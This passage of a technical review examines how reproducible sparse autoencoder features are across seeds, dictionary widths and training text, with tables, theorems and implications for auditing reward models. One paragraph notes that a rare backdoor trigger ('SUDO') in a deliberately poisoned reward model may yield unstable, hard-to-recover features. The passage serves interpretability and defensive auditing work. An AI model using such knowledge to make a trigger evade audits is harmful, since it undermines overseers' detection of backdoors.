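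Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, which let them compare each feature with 95 other runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. Just over half of the features were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The other 38% recurred in some runs but not reliably, so a single retraining would find some of them and miss others. (Elsewhere the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same setting, so a difference of a few points between studies means little.)

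They also tested Pythia-160M with the same dictionary width as Paulo and Belrose and found that about 10% of the features were unstable. That is far below Paulo and Belrose's result, where 35% of the features appeared in only one of nine runs. The model and width were the same, so they can't explain the gap. It more likely comes from Paulo and Belrose's extra test on encoder weights and their use of a feedforward network's output instead of the residual stream.

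Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.82, which looks much better than 42% partly because an average also counts pairs below the 0.7 cut-off. Agreement still seems to have been higher, since 83% of their pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. Their dictionary was half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, and they chose $k = 20$ because it gave the highest PW-MCC of the six values they tried between 20 and 640.

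One-to-one matching makes little difference to these results but takes far more time and memory. Gerasimov and colleagues found a 98% overlap between the sets of features matched by the two methods. For a dictionary of 131,000 features, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's study, needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to compute the one-to-one pairing.

An auditor can't always avoid retraining by comparing published SAEs, because these may share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs therefore can't show that a finding survives a change of seed.

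### Frequent features recur more often than rare ones

Song and colleagues grouped the matched features of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often both features in a pair were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

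The trend is clear, but the two extreme groups together contain only 1% of the pairs. The similarities also vary a lot within each group. In the second group, their standard deviation is 0.30, larger than the gap between that group's average and the average for the most frequent features. A feature's frequency is therefore only a weak predictor of whether it will recur.

Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern at the extremes. The most frequent features tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one. But between the extremes, features with better matches seemed to be active slightly less often.

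If rare features are also the least repeatable in reward models, the features for rare triggers, such as the word "SUDO" in the deliberately poisoned reward model, could be hard to reproduce. If an SAE is trained on ordinary text, such a trigger might appear only a few times in its training data, even though it has a large effect on the score.

Unstable features also tend to respond to different things than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each feature. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 could tell the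 two kinds apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy. Several of the features that Riggs and Brinkmann found in their preference model respond to fragments of URLs, so they may also be unstable, although nobody has retrained those SAEs to check.

A feature without a match can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose scored each feature's explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict which of 200 texts would activate the feature. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

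When two features match closely, their explanations are usually similar. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how similar the explanations were for matched pairs, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11, though each average came from only 20 pairs.

### More active features mean less agreement

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, the overlap between runs fell as the dictionary widened or $k$ increased. Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M, where the stable share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, 69% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active. That explains only part of the drop, because just 16% of the remaining features were stable.

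It isn't clear what this implies for Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM. One version has 192 active features, which is between the last two values that Lim and colleagues tested. But 192 is 5% of the length of SARM's activation vector, whereas even $k = 64$ is 12.5% of the length of Pythia-70M's. If this proportion matters more than the number of active features, SARM's dictionary could be fairly repeatable.

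How many features recur also depends on the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10 in GPT-2, and from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in the last layer of Pythia-160M than in its middle layers. The last layer is especially relevant to reward models because the reward head takes its output as input.

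### Are L1 or TopK dictionaries more repeatable?

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, and Chen and colleagues' results on Qwen, where TopK came last, mostly agree. Song and colleagues found the opposite on both of their models. In the table, the figures from Gerasimov and colleagues are for SAEs with about 60 active features, and the last two columns are from Song and colleagues.

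| SAE type | Stable, GPT-2 | Unstable, GPT-2 | Variance explained, GPT-2 | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 81% | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 52% | 9.7% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 3.4% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Dead features probably explain much of this contradiction. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including dead ones, whose directions are close to random. On Pythia-160M, the similarities for the L1 SAEs had a peak near zero, which Song and colleagues attribute to dead features. Suppose half the features are dead and have a similarity of about 0.15, as random directions would, while the live half have the same similarity as the TopK SAEs' features, 0.82. PW-MCC would then be 0.49, close to the 0.47 that Song and colleagues measured.

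The choice of metric can't be the whole explanation, though. Dead features would also count as unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' test, but only 0.3% of their L1 features were unstable, so almost none can have been dead. This may be because the researchers added a loss term that trains inactive features. The two groups' L1 SAEs seem to have trained very differently.

A simulation by Choi and colleagues also suggests that averaging cosine similarities over one-to-one pairs doesn't inherently favour TopK. They measured how well SAEs recovered known features with nonnegative activations, about 60 of which were active at a time. With 3,072 true features, ReLU and TopK SAEs both scored 0.98. With 6,144, ReLU scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81, and with 9,216, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23. These scores compare the SAEs with the true features rather than with each other, but the two measures were closely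 related in this simulation.

Song and colleagues also chose their settings differently, taking the one with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, whereas the other two groups compared types at similar sparsity. This gave TopK the advantage of a very low $k$. In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, reducing $k$ from 64 to 32 raised the stable share from 52% to 62%. That is still well below the 81% for the L1 SAE with 62 active features, so the low $k$ can't explain the reversal by itself. The selection may also have been unfair to the L1 SAE on Pythia-160M, because its best penalty was the largest of the six that Song and colleagues tried, and a larger one might have scored higher.

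Training length is a weaker explanation. Song and colleagues stopped at 500 million tokens, when agreement between the BatchTopK SAEs was still rising, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 1 billion. Doubling the training might reorder types with similar scores, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of 0.35.

It is still unclear why so many features in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had no counterpart, and why JumpReLU did so much better on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia-160M. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a feature as alive only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, a filter that could help here. Recomputing PW-MCC for the live features alone would show whether the features that Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs actually used differed between seeds.

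Any explanation is partly speculative without that test, but L1 SAEs seem to be more repeatable when few of their features die. However, their reconstruction is worse, which could leave more of a reward model's score unattributed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the L1 SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained and the TopK SAE 11%.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

The agreement expected by chance depends on the width of the dictionary and the length of the activation vector. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the closest of $n$ others is roughly

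$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}},$$

which is 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Matches above 0.7 are therefore almost impossible by chance at this size.

The baseline is higher when the activation vectors have fewer dimensions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived a more exact formula for the baseline, which predicted the similarity of random dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu applied it to a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, whose activation vectors have 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds reached an average best match of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level, which implies a baseline of 0.30. The same score would be further above chance in a larger model with higher-dimensional activations.

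Ratios to the baseline can also mislead when comparing models. The arithmetic model's baseline is 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times the random level. Liu measured ratios of 4.3 to 4.7 on Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors are eight times as long. The arithmetic model could not reach these ratios even with perfect agreement, so they don't show that the Pythia dictionaries agree better.

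To test whether stability reflects what a network has learned, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable, across a wide range of cut-offs for a match. Recurring features are therefore not just a product of the SAE's training method or the network's architecture.

Explanations written by a language model could still score highly for the random network's features, even though that network had learned nothing. In this experiment, measuring stability revealed the problem, while the labels did not. Audits of reward models could miss the same problem, because researchers often judge a feature by how well its label fits.

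### Reconstruction settles before the features do

An SAE's reconstruction error can stop improving long before its features become repeatable. In Liu's arithmetic model, the error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes an extreme case in which researchers with limited computing power trained SAEs on stored activations. Reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training brought the directions closer, but agreement in the features' activations and effects lagged. This lag matters for reward attribution because attribution depends on a feature's activation as well as its direction.

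Agreement between runs early in training can also overstate how repeatable the features are. When Liu reset dead features during training, a common way to bring them back into use, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.89 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of runs without resets.

Even long training doesn't remove all the disagreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. Extra training at that stage therefore seems to mostly help features that already recur in some of the runs.

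Too little training reduces recurrence much more. Lim and colleagues compared features that had a match in both other runs with features that had a match in neither, excluding rarely active ones. Features matched in both made up 15% of these two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

An SAE trained only on preference data could easily remain at the early stage. A dataset of 100,000 pairs with 200 tokens per response contains only 40 million tokens. Repeated passes through the data might help, as they did in Liu's small model, but nobody has measured how quickly features become repeatable in a reward model. Low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that the SAE has trained for long enough.

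### Predicting stability from a single run

Training several SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features would recur from a single dictionary. They computed six statistics for each feature and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish stable features from unstable ones. The most useful single statistic was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

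$$c_j = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i \in N_{10}(j)} \cos(a_i, a_j),$$

where $N_{10}(j)$ is the set of those neighbours. The table gives each statistic's AUROC (the AUC described earlier) for telling stable features from unstable ones.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | AUROC of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Increase in reconstruction error when the feature is removed | 0.802 | 0.867 |
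| Average activation when active | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of the encoder weights | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Frequency of activation | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder constant | 0.545 | 0.865 |

All six together reached 0.869, and leaving out frequency made no difference. This may be compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that frequent features are more repeatable, because Lim and colleagues excluded features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In Song and colleagues' data, the lowest similarities were among features below that limit. Frequency may help to identify very rare, unreliable features without being much use for ranking the rest.

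Lim and colleagues were surprised to find that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because every run should have to find a direction that nothing else can replace, while a crowded region would leave more freedom in how to arrange its features. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions represent important concepts, to which every run devotes many features.

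A less interesting explanation is that a crowded feature has more chances of a match, because the other dictionary is likely to have many features in the same region. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces. Lim and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing when the matched features were active. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was higher for the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87). The matches therefore seem to be genuine counterparts and not just nearby directions.

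They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps the distances between its features but destroys any correspondence with the first. No feature then had a match above 0.7. When they labelled the closest pairs as stable anyway, crowding predicted those labels no better than chance. The geometry of a single dictionary therefore can't alone explain why crowding predicts stability in the real dictionaries.

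The method works less well on a different model or after longer training. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the scores of classifiers fitted on those models directly. It scored 0.772 on GPT-2, but only when the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. With Pythia-70M's scaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. A classifier fitted on dictionaries trained for 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on dictionaries trained for 1 billion.

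An auditor could use neighbour crowding to choose which features of a reward model to check first, but not as a substitute for retraining. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs on language models, and training on preferences could change which regions of a dictionary are crowded. Their scores also leave out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. Finding out whether the prediction still works for a reward model would require training at least one set of SAEs on it with different seeds.

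## Which features recur when dictionary size or training data changes?

Features that are common in the training text are the most likely to recur when an SAE's width or training data changes. In tests on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of width 4,096 had a match in every wider dictionary, up to 131,072. Wider dictionaries also contain many features that narrower ones lack, and some of their features seem to blend simpler ones. Researchers disagree about whether extra width brings a dictionary closer to the model's own features.

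### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an earlier example, a feature for base64, which is a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a wider dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. If base64 lowered a reward model's score, an auditor using the wider dictionary would find three features that each seemed less important than the original.

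Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that responded to words starting with S but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active on that word. Removing it sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

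The same pressure towards sparsity that favours blended features causes this, because every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four perpendicular true features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers made the second feature occur only alongside the first, the learned version of the first stopped activating whenever the second was present, and the learned direction of the second became the sum of both.

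The first true feature was present in 25% of inputs and the second in 5%, so the learned feature missed a fifth of the cases where it should have activated. Matching by cosine similarity wouldn't reveal this, because the feature's direction was still correct. The blended direction would also count as a match for the second true feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A flattery feature in a reward model could similarly fail to activate on one very common compliment, and removing the feature would then understate how much the model rewards flattery.

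### Stitching features from one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved features from wider dictionaries into narrower ones, which they call stitching. If adding a feature lowers the narrower SAE's reconstruction error, the feature is novel and carries information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the SAE already had, and it has to replace the similar features rather than be added alongside them.

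Testing every combination of features would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. On GPT-2, adding a feature from a wider dictionary to a narrower one usually lowered the error if the feature had no counterpart there with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no such counterpart in the dictionary of width 768, and adding them reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The narrower SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, compared with 13% for the wider SAE. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of features passed the 0.7 cut-off, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain most of the unmatched features.

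The narrower dictionaries are therefore incomplete. But some features in the wider dictionaries each resembled several features in the narrower ones, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, need only one active. A sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" if the dictionary has room for all nine.

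One way to look for features that combine simpler ones is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. A meta-SAE with 2,304 features, trained on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, used about four of its features to rebuild each direction. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into components for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

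Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a unique and complete set of basic features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. The evidence for incompleteness is strong, but the evidence that features in wide dictionaries are combinations is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Finding shared components also doesn't show that the language model uses them as units. The components of an Android feature included Californian cities, which looks more like an association than part of the concept.

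### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a more optimistic view. They start from a postulate: a model represents every text $x$ as a sparse sum of true features, which they call atoms,

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $A$ contains $M$ directions of length one and the code $z(x)$ has at most $K$ active features, all with positive activations. To keep different codes distinguishable, the directions must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $2K$-sparse $v$ and some fixed $\gamma > 0$.

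The classical uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries with the same width and the same limit on active features. Peng and colleagues let both vary. Suppose the texts use every combination of $K$ of the $M$ true features, with sufficiently varied activations. Then no dictionary that meets the same kind of isometry condition can reproduce every text exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ active features on some texts. With exactly $M$ features and a limit of $K$ active features, the only solution is the true dictionary, up to order.

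The bound on width comes from a counting argument. Suppose a rival dictionary always has fewer than $2K$ active features. Each true direction is then a sum of rival features. Any $K$ true directions together involve at most $2K-1$ rival features, because these features all appear in one of the rival's codes. Any set of up to $2K$ true directions is linearly independent, so it involves at least as many rival features as it has members. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that every true direction can be paired with a different rival feature, so the rival can't be narrower than the true dictionary.

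The "blue square" dictionary uses fewer active features than the theorem allows, so the coloured shapes must violate the theorem's assumptions. They do so in two ways. No shape is both red and blue, so some combinations never occur. And if colour and shape always have the same strength, one direction can represent both. If blue could have an activation of 1 while square had 2, a single "blue square" direction couldn't reproduce the result. Whether such combinations describe a real model efficiently therefore depends partly on how much its features' activations vary.

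### Why common features should come first

Real dictionaries are probably too narrow to hold every true feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which true feature $i$ is active, with the features numbered from most to least common. For a dictionary of width $m$, the tail is the combined frequency of all the features that wouldn't fit if it kept only the $m$ most common:

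$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

The dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Keeping the $m$ most common features gives an error of at most a constant times $T(m)$, so the best dictionary does at least as well. A dictionary that misrepresented a feature much more common than the whole tail would have a larger error than that.

The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the correct limit $K$, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible at its width, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. Even then, it covers few features. If frequencies fall as $1/j^2$, the tail is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem covers about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ features. With $C = 1$, that is 64 features at width 4,096 and 362 at width 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations, so the bound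 is probably far from tight.

A third theorem allows for hierarchies, such as a parent feature for music and child features for jazz and opera. It guarantees that a wide enough dictionary contains features that are active on nearly the same texts as the parent and each child, if the family is common enough. It doesn't guarantee their directions, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p),$$

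where $p$ is the parent and $c$ the child. Both sides have the same active features.

This freedom can change the sign of a feature's contribution to the reward. Suppose a parent feature for safety topics adds 2 points to the score and a child feature for refusals adds 1, with both activations equal to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the parent's contribution becomes 4 and the child's becomes −1. The total is still 3, but one auditor would find that refusals raise the score and another that they lower it, even though their refusal features are active on the same responses.

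### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million text embeddings from each of two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The widths doubled from 512 to 131,072, and $k$ rose from 32 to 128. They call a feature persistent if one-to-one matching finds it a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. For Gemini, they also trained SAEs with a second seed at three widths:

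| Width | $k$ | Wider dictionaries | Gemini, matched across seeds | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The persistence figure of about 70% is for width 4,096, and persistence was lower at 512 and 32,768. At width 4,096, changing only the seed left 13% of the Gemini features unmatched, and requiring a match in all five wider dictionaries left 27% unmatched. At 32,768, changing only the seed left 45% unmatched, so extra width isn't the main reason features fail to recur there.

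Matching features by activations instead of directions gave somewhat lower persistence at width 4,096 (59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron). Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, frequency alone distinguished persistent features from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92, but the link was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs of width 16,384 on five different collections of text. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of features matched. At most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, matched, and the share was usually close to zero. Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, because a small change in the data can freely rotate components with similar variance. Some of the collections also overlap, and one contains all the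 others, so the highest match rates may come from SAEs that shared much of their training text. Features that occurred often in both collections were much more likely to match.

The last test used hierarchies with known labels: word prefixes, places and species. On average at each level of the hierarchy, the best single feature for a category was most accurate at width 65,536 or 131,072. Some parent features disappeared at medium widths and returned at larger ones. At width 512, one Gemini feature was active on at least 88% of the test words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the best feature for the letter "a" was active on all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other groups, which had their own features. At width 131,072, a single feature was again active on at least 93% of each group.

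Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog" that is active for both animals. With room for two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but each animal then needs two active features, so $k$ must also be large enough. The dip disappeared when they gave the narrower dictionaries the same $k$ of 128 as the widest ones, so too small a $k$ seems to have caused much of the splitting.

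### Do the two accounts conflict?

Most of the results are compatible because they measure different things. Leask and colleagues found that many features of a wide dictionary were missing from a narrower one, while Peng and colleagues found most features of a narrow dictionary in wider ones. A wide dictionary can keep nearly all of a narrow one's features and still consist mostly of new ones, since at most about 3% of the features at width 131,072 could have a one-to-one partner at width 4,096.

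The sparsity settings may explain why Leask and colleagues found so many combinations. They used the same sparsity penalty at every width, and the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 even as the dictionary became 128 times as wide. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that an SAE will combine a parent and child feature when it has too few active features to represent them separately. Extra width alone wouldn't prevent this, because the penalty would still favour combining them.

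Raising $k$ isn't always better, and nobody knows the correct value for a real model. In Peng and colleagues' test at width 4,096, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced persistence from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) show how correlations can distort features. The SAE mixed part of one true feature into the learned direction of another when the two tended to occur together, and mixed in a negative part when they tended to occur apart.

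The two groups also mean different things by "the same feature". Leask and colleagues use the cut-off to predict whether a feature adds information to an SAE, and they lowered it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Peng and colleagues use 0.7 as a test of recurrence, which a blend of features can pass. Their "ab" feature at width 2,048 was roughly $0.85\,a_{\text{ab}} + 0.36\,a_{\text{a}}$, in terms of directions from the widest dictionary. Those directions are nearly perpendicular, so the blend has a cosine of about 0.85 with the later "ab" feature and counts as a match. The "a" feature at that width also matches its later counterpart by direction, even though it misses most "ab", "ap" and "as" words. A high rate of persistence by direction can therefore hide the splitting that Leask and colleagues describe.

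Recurrence doesn't prove that there are atoms, either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers data spread around a circle, with no special directions. An SAE can cover the circle with 4, 8 or 24 features, each active on its own arc, and the extra features may displace rarer ones elsewhere. If one SAE has four evenly spaced features and another has eight, each of the four is within 22.5 degrees of one of the eight, a cosine of at least 0.92, so all four would count as persistent. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated atoms can also produce curved shapes, and they recovered such structure in dates from 12 month-related features. Their result shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not which one is right.

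Peng and colleagues expect dictionaries with enough width and a well-chosen $k$ to converge on the model's atoms, while Leask and colleagues doubt that any width will give canonical units. The results support Peng and colleagues' view for common features, but agreement between seeds is 54.5% at width 32,768, which is far from convergence.

Their evidence also comes only from embedding models, and they name the residual streams of language models as an obvious next test. Like an embedding, a reward model's last hidden state has to represent a whole response. But the reward model is trained only to predict preferences, so its hidden state may keep different information.

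### How the training text changes the features

The amount of training text affects which features recur, even when its source stays the same. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the larger run, rising to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run. The 100,000-pair preference dataset considered earlier, at about 40 million tokens, would fall within this range.

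Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tested how the kind of text affects agreement between two seeds. They trained TopK SAEs on text that the language model had generated itself and on three sets of instructions with answers. The table shows the share of features that matched across seeds:

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | 71% | 29% |
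| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the lower figures to text unlike the model's training data. The results only partly support this explanation, since two of the instruction sets made no difference on the smaller model. On five other language models, ordinary web text gave about the same agreement as self-generated text or slightly more. Most runs also used only 100 million tokens, so the dictionaries may have needed longer training on some kinds of text. The low figure for FLAN may not apply to a reward model and its preference data, because the reward model was trained on that data and it is therefore less unfamiliar than instructions were to Pythia.

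The closest evidence on preference data comes from a test of refusals in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for this model, one trained on chat conversations and the other on web text, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. The test uses a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. One feature from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 features from the web SAE combined. The web SAE's nearest feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb".

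This difference was smaller on general measures of fit. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web SAE 75%. The training text also mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for web text. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of text and model, so they couldn't measure how much of the gap came from the seed. But the gap is large, and the recovery principle probably explains it. Harmful requests are common enough in chat data for an SAE to learn a separate feature for them, but they are rare in web text.

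An SAE trained on preference data and one trained on general text should share features that are common in both datasets and differ on those that are common in only one. If a refusal feature appears only in the preference-trained dictionary, that is weak evidence against the feature, because general text may contain too few refusals for the other SAE to learn it. Zhang and colleagues' reward model, SARM, could have the same problem because its features come from web text. It may lack a separate feature for a behaviour that is rare on the web but strongly affects people's choices.

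General text has an advantage when preference data is too uniform. In the earlier example of citations and formal tone, web text would supply the missing informal writing with citations, so an SAE trained on the reward model's activations for that text might separate citations from tone. Training on both kinds of text, as Shi and colleagues did for their safety features, is a sensible compromise, but they didn't test whether it made the features more repeatable.

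## Why do some features have no match, and can training prevent it?

A feature can lack a match in a second dictionary because the second SAE missed what the feature captures, or because it covers the same region of activation space with different directions. The second cause probably explains many of the unmatched features in language models, but the evidence doesn't show how many. Several training methods make dictionaries agree more often. Most of them either keep only the features that recur or push every run towards the same directions, and neither approach ensures that the resulting features are correct.

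Two dictionaries can be equally good and still have no matches. Suppose the data points are $(1,1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0,1)$. One SAE learns the four coordinate directions $a_1, \ldots, a_4$, and another learns

$$b_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad b_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad b_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad b_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Both dictionaries reproduce each point exactly, using two features with activations of 1. For example, the first point is $a_1 + a_2$ in one dictionary and $b_1 + b_2$ in the other. But every feature in one dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 with every feature in the other, so no features match.

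Neither SAE missed anything here, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. A point such as $(2,1,0,0)$ would, because it requires two active features in the first dictionary and four in the second.

Comparing the regions that the unmatched features occupy in each run is a better way to distinguish the two explanations than checking whether the second dictionary can reproduce an unmatched feature's direction. A dictionary much wider than the activation vector can usually reproduce any direction, whichever explanation is correct.

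### Unstable features lie in a similar region in every run

Gerasimov and colleagues made this comparison for their GPT-2 SAEs. They used effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ be the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the directions. These values measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

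$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

It equals 3 if the set extends equally along three axes, and is close to 1 if a single axis dominates.

In sets of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 of the 768 dimensions (0.65), while stable features had about 620 (0.81). Features with a match in at most 1% of the other runs had about 450 (0.59).

The region was also similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of the unstable features in another run as in their own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked about equally well on another.

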